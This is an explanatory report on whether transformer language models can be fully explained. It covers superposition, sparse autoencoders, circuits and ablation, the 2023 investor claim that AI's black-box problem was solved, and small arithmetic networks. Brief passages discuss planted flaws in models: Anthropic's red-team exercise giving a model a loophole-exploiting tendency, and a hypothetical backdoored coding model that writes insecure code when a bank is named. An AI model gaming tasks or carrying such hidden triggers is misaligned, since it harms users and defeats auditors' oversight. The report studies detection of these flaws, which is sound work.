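# Can Transformer Models Be Explained Completely? The Evidence For and Against

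## What it would mean to explain a transformer completely

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Millions or billions of numbers, called weights, determine the network's computations. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those computations are. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

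Some investors and researchers have argued that the field's tools can explain every stage of a transformer, and that models with open weights (weights that anyone may download) are therefore transparent. Critics answer that the successes come from tiny networks, single tasks or partial samples. The dispute is partly about the facts and partly about what "explain" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. A practical goal such as watching a model for one kind of bad behaviour may require understanding only a few components on a narrow range of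 inputs, but predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires something close to a complete explanation, which would account for every stage, on all inputs, with nothing relevant left over.

### One prompt from start to finish

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has five tokens, one per word. The software then looks up each token's list of numbers in a table of weights called the embedding. The list has a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every later stage adds its results.

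The layers come next, and each consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and for each token $i$ a head computes weights $A_{ij}$ over that token and all earlier ones, which sum to 1. Suppose that at "is" one head gives 0.7 to "France", 0.2 to "capital" and 0.1 to the rest. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at token $j$, the head computes

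$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

and adds $h_i$ to the stream at "is". What arrives there is mostly a transformed copy of whatever stood at "France". Two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the weights $A_{ij}$, so the choice of where to copy from is separate from the choice of what to copy.

The MLP block processes each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation. The simplest such function is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Another matrix converts the activations of all the neurons into a list as long as the stream, and the block adds that list to the stream.

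Every block adds its output to the stream, so after the last layer the stream at "is" equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP blocks, apart from some rescaling along the way. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the software exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "London" and "a", with logits of 6, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 94%, 5% and 2%.

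Anyone who has the weights can print every number in this chain. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a plain-language summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this work with neuroscience and notes that researchers can record all the neurons of an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. The arithmetic is fully known, but nobody can tell just by looking at it why it produces the model's behaviour.

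The individual numbers in a transformer's residual stream can be measured precisely, but they have no meaning by themselves. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the stream's coordinate system, and every matrix that touches it to match, which would change these numbers without changing the model's behaviour. The stream also combines the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

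In some very small models, the weights can be understood. A transformer with no layers is just the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, which amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which ("Barack", then "Obama"). For a model with one layer of attention and no MLP block, Elhage and colleagues could still rewrite the weights as tables, this time showing how an earlier token and the present one jointly raise the odds of a third. They had much less success with MLP blocks and called this a major weakness of their work. Two years later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), also from Anthropic, described a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block as more or less "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

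### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Writing down what each neuron in an MLP block responds to can explain some neurons in image models, but it often fails in language models because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an earlier study, from 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

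Researchers therefore look for a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. They usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, where each axis is one activation. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. If features are directions, an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. But in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any of them, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features.

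The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why neurons are polysemantic. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Space their directions evenly, so that the tips form an equilateral triangle:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

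A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. When only feature 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are both 0.5, half the true strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so the features can't be recovered from it.

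This loss is called interference, and it is tolerable only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together on 1 in 10,000 inputs. The example also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. If the two coordinates are two neurons, the first neuron changes with all three features, and a value of −0.5 fits feature 2 and feature 3 equally well.

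Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They built small networks that had to compress a list of artificial features $x$ into a narrower layer and recover it as $\text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$. With two dimensions and five features that were often present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare and equally important, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Without the final ReLU, storing more features than there were dimensions never helped. They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, by dividing its squared length by the total squared overlap of all features with its direction. In the triangle, each feature gets $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$ of a dimension, so the three together fill exactly two dimensions.

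Real language models have many rare features to store. "Toy Models of Superposition" gives the example of its authors' own names, which presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. But the paper also says it is very unclear how far its toy results carry over to real models, and the 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B also raises doubts about superposition.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on–off neuron and a dataset with four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens,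 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though a model with one neuron has only one direction and so cannot have overlapping ones.

Elhage and colleagues give a safety argument for listing all of a model's features. A full list would let researchers make claims about every feature, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in a given set of circuits. With a partial list, they could say only that nobody has found such a feature yet.

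### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions out of many, then recovering the directions is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made this argument at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues, and both teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small, separate network trained to rebuild the studied model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary.

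Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formulas. The encoder takes an activation vector $z$ and computes a strength for every dictionary entry:

$$h(z) = \text{ReLU}(z W_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

The decoder multiplies each strength by the direction of its entry and adds everything up:

$$\hat z = h(z)\, W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Training then minimises a loss with two terms, the squared error of the rebuilt vector and a penalty on the sum of the strengths:

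$$L = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z) \rVert_1$$

The dictionary has more entries than $z$ has numbers. In Bricken and colleagues' main run, it had 4,096 entries for 512 neurons. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input accurately while spreading it over so many entries that none of them meant anything.

As a worked example, suppose the dictionary consists of the triangle's three directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the encoder uses the same directions, and the constants $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are zero. For the activation $z = (0.9,\ 0.1)$, the dot products are 0.90, −0.36 and −0.54. The ReLU turns these into strengths of (0.9, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (0.9, 0). The reconstruction error is (0, 0.1), and its square is 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.09, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.100.

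The strengths (0.958, 0.115, 0) reconstruct (0.9, 0.1) exactly, but they sum to 1.073, so the loss is 0.107, higher than the inexact version's 0.100. If $\alpha$ is lowered to 0.05, the exact version has the lower loss, 0.054 against 0.055. The loss can also be reduced by making strengths too small. At $\alpha = 0.1$, reporting a strength of 0.85 for entry 1 instead of 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.0975, though the reconstruction gets worse. Shu and colleagues call this shrinkage bias, and several later designs are meant to remove it. One of them drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths.

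So an SAE trained this way will generally leave part of the activation unreconstructed, because its training trades accuracy against sparsity. The loss can't be used to tell whether the leftover (0, 0.1) is noise or a piece of the computation that the dictionary lacks. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 addresses how large the leftover is in practice. Sharkey and colleagues raise a further problem that would remain even with a perfect SAE. Its dictionary describes activations but doesn't explain how the weights turn one set of activations into the next.

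### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is meant to fill that gap. It is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates the best-known circuit with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". At "Sally", a head in an early layer adds information about the previous token, "Aunt", to the stream. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer gives most of its attention to the position with that information and copies "Sally" into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues, who named the later head an induction head, found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected, since the procedure has two steps.

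Researchers test an explanation like this by ablation. They replace a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then run the model again to see what changes. Sharkey and colleagues describe the last of these replacements. For example, researchers can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save one activation, and insert it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the difference between the two answers depends on something in that activation.

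The test cannot detect components that respond only to what the two prompts share. A component that makes the answer a city, for example, would hold the same value in both runs, so swapping it would change nothing. The result therefore depends on which prompts the researcher compares. An inserted value can also put the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the task. Ablation is still much better evidence than a list of texts on which a component is active, since such a list shows only a correlation. The criteria for judging a whole circuit are discussed with the case of GPT-2 small, where researchers developed them.

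Sharkey and colleagues sort this work into a cycle of three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. SAEs are used for decomposition, and ablation is used mainly for validation. They criticize the field for often treating its hypotheses as conclusions.

### Four meanings of "fully explained"

Someone who says that a model is fully explained may mean that every component has a label, that every activation can be rebuilt, that the algorithm is known, or that the model's behaviour on unseen inputs is predictable. These are different achievements. A network with two neurons is enough to pull them apart. It takes a number $x$ and returns its absolute value:

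$$a = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad \text{output} = a + b$$

The labels "active on positive numbers" and "active on negative numbers" are correct and cover every neuron. But a network that returns $a - b$, which equals $x$, has the same neurons with the same labels. Someone who knows only the labels therefore cannot tell whether an input of −3 gives 3 or −3.

Rebuilding the activations is even easier. If we record them on a thousand inputs and give each recording its own dictionary entry, we can reconstruct every recording perfectly with a single active entry, which is as sparse as possible. But this dictionary contains no algorithm and is useless on a new input. Sharkey and colleagues point to this limiting case when they warn against simply enlarging SAE dictionaries until the error disappears.

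Suppose someone states the algorithm: split the input by sign, flip the negative part, and add. This is correct, but it does not determine the activations, because neuron $a$ could hold $2x$ and the output could count it at half weight. It also does not guarantee correct predictions outside the range where anyone has checked it. If the network had a third neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x - 100)$, also added to the output, that neuron would stay at zero on inputs between −1 and 1, and the stated algorithm would be correct there. But at $x = 150$ the network would return 200, while the algorithm predicts 150.

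Finally, it is possible to predict a network's outputs without knowing how it works. Someone who guesses that the original network returns its input's distance from zero will be right for every input. The same guess is also right for a network that computes $x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which has one neuron and works differently. Similarly, a second copy of a language model, run under the same settings, predicts the first one perfectly but explains nothing. This is presumably why Sharkey and colleagues' definition requires the prediction to come from knowledge of the mechanisms.

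A complete explanation, in this report's sense, would have to provide all four on every input. Most published claims are about one or two of them.

### Five questions to ask of any claim

1. Which model? The induction heads of 2021 came from models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. GPT-3, which was already in use at the time, has 96 layers with both kinds of block, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that they remained "a very long way" from fully reverse engineering such models.

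2. On which inputs? Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which human annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an older language model, depending on the dataset from which the example texts came. They also cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task and still be a poor guide to any single input.

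3. What share, and a share of what? A percentage of neurons labelled, a percentage of activations rebuilt and a percentage of outputs predicted have different denominators, and none of them converts into another.

4. Checked how? A description that sounds right is weak evidence, because researchers have found equally plausible descriptions for directions that they had picked arbitrarily. Better checks put the explanation at risk. One can use it to predict a component's activations on new text, or the effect of an ablation before running it. One can build a replacement part by hand from the explanation and see whether the network still works, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curve detectors in an image model. Or one can try the method on a network whose algorithm is known in advance.

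5. At what cost? Standard SAEs require a separate network for every layer, typically with more parameters than the layer itself, and circuit work consumes a great deal of researchers' time. The price decides whether a result on one model can be repeated on the next. When Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review in 2025, they knew of no public attempt to apply dictionaries of this kind to every activation space in even one model.

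## The 2023 claim that AI's black box problem had been solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter to President Biden about open-source AI. The signatories wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes because nobody can see the logic behind their conclusions, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so secured the integrity of open-source models. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.

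The firm later repeated the sentence in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The sentence was directly relevant because the inquiry covered open and closed models, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In December 2023, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, gave a third version to a US Senate AI Insight Forum. His *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) says that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". It also says that "America's place as a technological beacon" was at stake. a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* contains the same sentence about the beacon, with the U.K. in place of America. The firm seems to have adapted one text for several audiences. It did not specify which advances it meant.

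The firm needed the sentence to support the argument in Casado's statement that open-source software is safer than closed software because so many people check every line of it for flaws. This argument works for ordinary software because a programmer can read a line of code and work out what it does. But an openly released model consists mostly of weights, which nobody can read in that way. More reviewers help only if they can understand what they are reviewing, so Casado's argument applies to AI models only if someone has solved the black box problem.

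The signatories were responding to Biden's executive order on AI. McNamara, a signatory, complained in *Open Source AI* (2023) that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source development. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, said in an interview that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI startups and academics get louder in D.C.*, 2024). The firm invests in AI companies, and Casado has acknowledged his bias. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said (Fortune, 2024).

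### Rejections and concessions

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". He did not think it was a reasonable misinterpretation of the research. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that the statement "we don't understand how neural networks work" was quite accurate. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda still called models "mysterious black boxes". The senators had also heard the opposite of Casado's claim from Michael Capps, another witness in the same series of forums. He told them that the dangers of black-box AI were well known and well documented, though he was promoting an alternative to neural networks.

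Nanda and Gao worked for companies that sell closed models, so they could be suspected of an interest too. But two of the claim's own backers admitted it was wrong. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", though he added that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado, when pressed, acknowledged that the claim wasn't true. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article about the firm's campaign against a Californian AI bill, reported that Casado still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline several months later. The firm did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have asked the American or British government to correct the record.

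### The strongest version, in six steps

The firm's statement was false. A similar argument that names actual methods instead of unspecified advances is much better, though neither Casado nor the firm put it this way.

1. *Anyone who has the weights can read and alter every activation.* This was true in 2023 for every open-weight model of any size, and it is a real advantage over testing a model through a chat window. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (January 2024), which the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) quotes, Stephen Casper and colleagues wrote that such access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it further).

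2. *The activations decompose into meaningful features.* Here there was evidence in 2023, but only from small models. Bricken and colleagues had published their work on a one-layer model a month before the letter. Nobody knew whether the activations of a large commercial model would come apart in the same way. (If neurons are "already clean", as an October 2026 claim about Qwen3-32B has it, this step may not need a separate dictionary at all.)

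3. *Sparse autoencoders find these features at every stage of the model.* Nobody had shown this in 2023. Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, came in 2024, and Sharkey and colleagues still knew of no attempt at full coverage in 2025.

4. *Researchers can trace how the features interact.* By 2023 researchers had traced a few circuits by hand, such as induction heads, but these consisted mostly of attention heads in small models and did not connect thousands of learned features. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, wrote that one year earlier "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and had no reason to play down what his company could do in 2023.

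5. *Other AI models can label the features, even at frontier scale.* OpenAI had tried part of this in May 2023, when it used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. By OpenAI's own scoring, most of the descriptions were poor.

6. *So anyone with open weights can verify what a model will do.* Nobody had done this for any commercial language model in 2023.

When the letter was written, the first step was well established, evidence from very small models supported the second, and the third, on which the rest depends, was still a research plan.

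A year later, an independent laboratory called Transluce provided the best illustration of how the argument might work. Its researchers studied Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. For each neuron in the model, they collected the text that activated it most strongly, and they trained a second AI model to summarise the results in English. They then asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, which language models of the time often got wrong. Llama answered 9.11. Some of the neurons most active on this prompt had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 if the numbers are dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

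Outsiders used public weights to find the cause of an error and then confirmed it by intervening, which is the sort of thing the firm's letter promised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that he started applauding as soon as the demonstration was over. He also pointed out that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything a single one means. He drew a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what each number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it.

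The Transluce researchers also started from an error that everyone could see, whereas verification has to work when nobody knows whether there is an error, or where. Labels for the activations behind a fault are enough to find it, but ruling faults out requires a list with nothing relevant missing, as Elhage and colleagues argued about deceptive features. Good but partial success at the other five steps therefore does not imply success at the sixth.

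A defender of the letter could reply that nobody completely verifies ordinary open-source software either. Serious bugs remain in public code for years, and people still reasonably prefer code they can inspect. The argument would then be only that anyone can look for problems in a model with open weights, and that some people will find them. Judging by the Transluce case, I think this is correct, and it was a fair argument for open weights in 2023 too. But people could find some problems in a model that is still mostly a black box, so this argument can't support the statement that the black box problem had been resolved.

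### Three kinds of transparency

Part of the confusion comes from the word "transparent", which people use for open weights, disclosed training data and an explained computation. Suppose a company releases a coding model that someone has secretly trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt names a certain bank.

With open weights, an outsider can run the model on as many prompts as her computing budget allows, record its activations and train it further. But the model will look normal unless one of her prompts happens to name the bank.

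With the training data, she could search for the examples that taught the model this habit, and might find them even if she had never thought to test for it. But she would have to trust that the company really used the data it published. Mithril Security's *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling* warns that the industry has no technical way to prove which data and code produced a given set of weights. Mithril sells tools in this area, but the gap it describes is real, since the weights carry no readable record of their origin.

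An explanation of the computation would let her find the mechanism that responds to the bank's name, without guessing the trigger or seeing the data. Only this third kind of transparency would solve the black box problem.

A developer can provide any one of these without the others. Anthropic has published explanations of parts of Claude but not the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same model. Many companies release weights with little information about the data. Ho and Liang (2024), of Stanford University, stress that the openness of a model depends on its weights, documentation, data and computing resources as well as its source code.

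One can argue for open weights without claiming that the black box problem has been solved. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which LeCun also signed, says that openness speeds up the understanding of AI's risks by allowing independent research. It treats understanding as a goal, whereas the letter to Biden treated it as already achieved. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* emphasises that open tools are cheap and that developers can modify them freely. The firm also signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter that appeals to competition and American technological leadership.

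### Whether the laboratories' publicity was to blame

Casper, who also worked on Sharkey and colleagues' review, held the laboratories partly responsible. After Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet results in May 2024, he argued that when people in government come to believe interpretability is solved, one has to ask where they got the idea. He granted that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, and his colleagues did a good job of noting how much work remained. But he expected unqualified statements, such as the claim that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models, to contribute to the misconception.

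Other researchers found this unfair. They replied that the paper itself warns that it is unclear whether the method gets at what researchers fundamentally care about. Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead, though the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. One of these researchers concluded that Anthropic's publicity had not misled the firm, and that the firm had misled governments. Another thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively in case someone misuses their statements, but conceded that this might not be worth it.

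Casper's example is a poor explanation of the 2023 letter, because the paper with that statement appeared six months after the letter. In November 2023 the most prominent recent result was Bricken and colleagues' work, and anyone who read that paper would have seen how small the model was. But politicians and investors mostly read summaries and headlines, so Casper may still be right about the general effect of such publicity.

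Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accuses AI companies of the opposite fault, building stories around the black box that make their models seem like mysterious moral agents. The term, it argues, refers only to the difficulty of clarifying the statistics by which a model links words. The two criticisms are compatible, because a company can overstate both how strange its models are and how well it understands them.

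### Amodei's claim of April 2025

Amodei's essay started from the opposite premise to the firm's letter. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI companies do not understand how their own creations work, and that this alarm is justified. He then argued that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track.

He said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Nobody has counted the total, but if his guess is right, the features found amount to roughly 3% of the concepts at most. Researchers had also found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

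Amodei also asked how knowing all the concepts and circuits would be useful, and admitted there was still a gap between theory and practical value. His main evidence that the gap could close was an experiment at Anthropic. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, and some of these used interpretability tools productively. The result is encouraging, but the blue teams knew there was something to find. Amodei's account also doesn't separate what the interpretability tools contributed from what the teams learned by other means.

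In the essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, a "true 'MRI for AI'", within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Separately from this forecast, Anthropic set a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It chose the earlier date because Amodei feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

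Neither date is for a complete explanation. Amodei was hoping for something like a medical scan, which lets a doctor find a tumour without being able to explain everything the body does. It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met even the 2027 target, because "most model problems" is a share of a total that includes undiscovered problems. Researchers can plant flaws in a model and measure how many are detected, but real problems may be harder to find.

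Amodei's policy conclusions also differed from the firm's. Casado had argued that "overbearing regulations" were unnecessary because the black box problem had been solved. Amodei thought interpretability was too immature for governments to require, since it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, and to restrict chip exports to China to give researchers more time. He also had a commercial interest in interpretability, and wrote openly that Anthropic would try to use it to gain an advantage.

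Reports from 2026 are closer to Amodei's account of the difficulties than to the 2023 claim. In June 2026, *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*, a post by another venture capital firm, SignalFire, described a *New York Times* article on interpretability researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the startup Goodfire. The researchers were still struggling to map even small parts of their models, and one Google DeepMind lead said he had grown disillusioned with a popular technique after working on it for a year.

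## Modular addition: small networks explained almost in full

The best case for complete explanation comes from small networks that do arithmetic. In modular addition, the count returns to zero after the largest number, much as 10 plus 3 makes 1 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Every input was two numbers followed by an equals sign, so there were only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

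The researchers trained the network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. It quickly got the training pairs right but still failed on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. By then the weights had to contain some general method of addition.

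### Adding on a circle

The method they found works with angles. The embedding places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, and it does so several times with different spacings. Each circle has a frequency $k$, and on that circle the number $a$ sits at the angle

$$w_k a, \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The network represents each input number as a point on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of the point's angle. It relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, for example, increasing the input by 1 moves the point 14/113 of the way around the circle, or about 45°.

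On such a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network has only cosines and sines to work with, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha$ is the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ the angle of $b$, they are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

At frequency 14, the number 50 has an angle of 70.1°, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940, and 80 has an angle of 328.1°, with cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. For 50 + 80, the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 ≈ 0.79, and the second gives 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 ≈ 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle of 17.

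For every possible answer $c$, the final matrices then compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other, but at a single frequency the difference can be tiny. At frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 is only about 3° away from 17. The network solves this problem by adding up the scores from all five circles:

| Frequency | Answer 17 (right) | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
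|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If all five waves count equally, 1 and 33 tie for the highest score among the 112 wrong answers, with only about half the score of the correct answer, 17.

The identities require the network to multiply a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. A weighted sum can't do this, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the numbers it copies by attention weights, which here also depend on $a$ and $b$. Two of the four heads did this, for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two only strengthened the signal, so the MLP block has to produce the remaining products.

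### How well the explanation held up

Nanda and colleagues fitted the predicted sum of five cosine waves to the network's logits for every pair of inputs and every possible answer. The fit accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. They also found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency captured more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

They then changed parts of the network and measured the effect on the loss, which is zero if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1 and about 4.7 if it guesses evenly among 113 answers. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised it by 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five cosines and five sines raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Keeping only the key frequencies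 in the logits reduced the original loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

The explanation also solved a separate puzzle, which was why accuracy on new pairs jumped late in training. The researchers tracked the key frequencies during training and found that the circular method had been growing for thousands of passes while accuracy stayed low. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers.

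This is excellent evidence about the algorithm, but it leaves part of the network unexplained. In the replacement test, the researchers left untouched the 79 neurons that did not meet the 85% standard. The predicted logits also had a lower loss than the real ones, which suggests that the algorithm is right but that the formula omits something that makes the network slightly worse. And the researchers described the MLP block's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Their claim to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" therefore fits the third of the four meanings of "fully explained", and does not cover every stage.

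### A second algorithm for the same sums

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the method described above the "clock". In some networks, they fixed the attention weights so that the heads could no longer multiply. These networks still learned to add, using a method the researchers called the "pizza".

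The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints lie on the line through the centre that joins 2 and 8. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, as if the dial were cut into slices. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that the clock method multiplies parts of the two embeddings, whereas the first step of the pizza method only adds them. The pizza method then needs absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute, as in the two-neuron network described earlier.

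Numbers on opposite sides of the dial cause trouble. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the logits shows the same weakness:

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| \; \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

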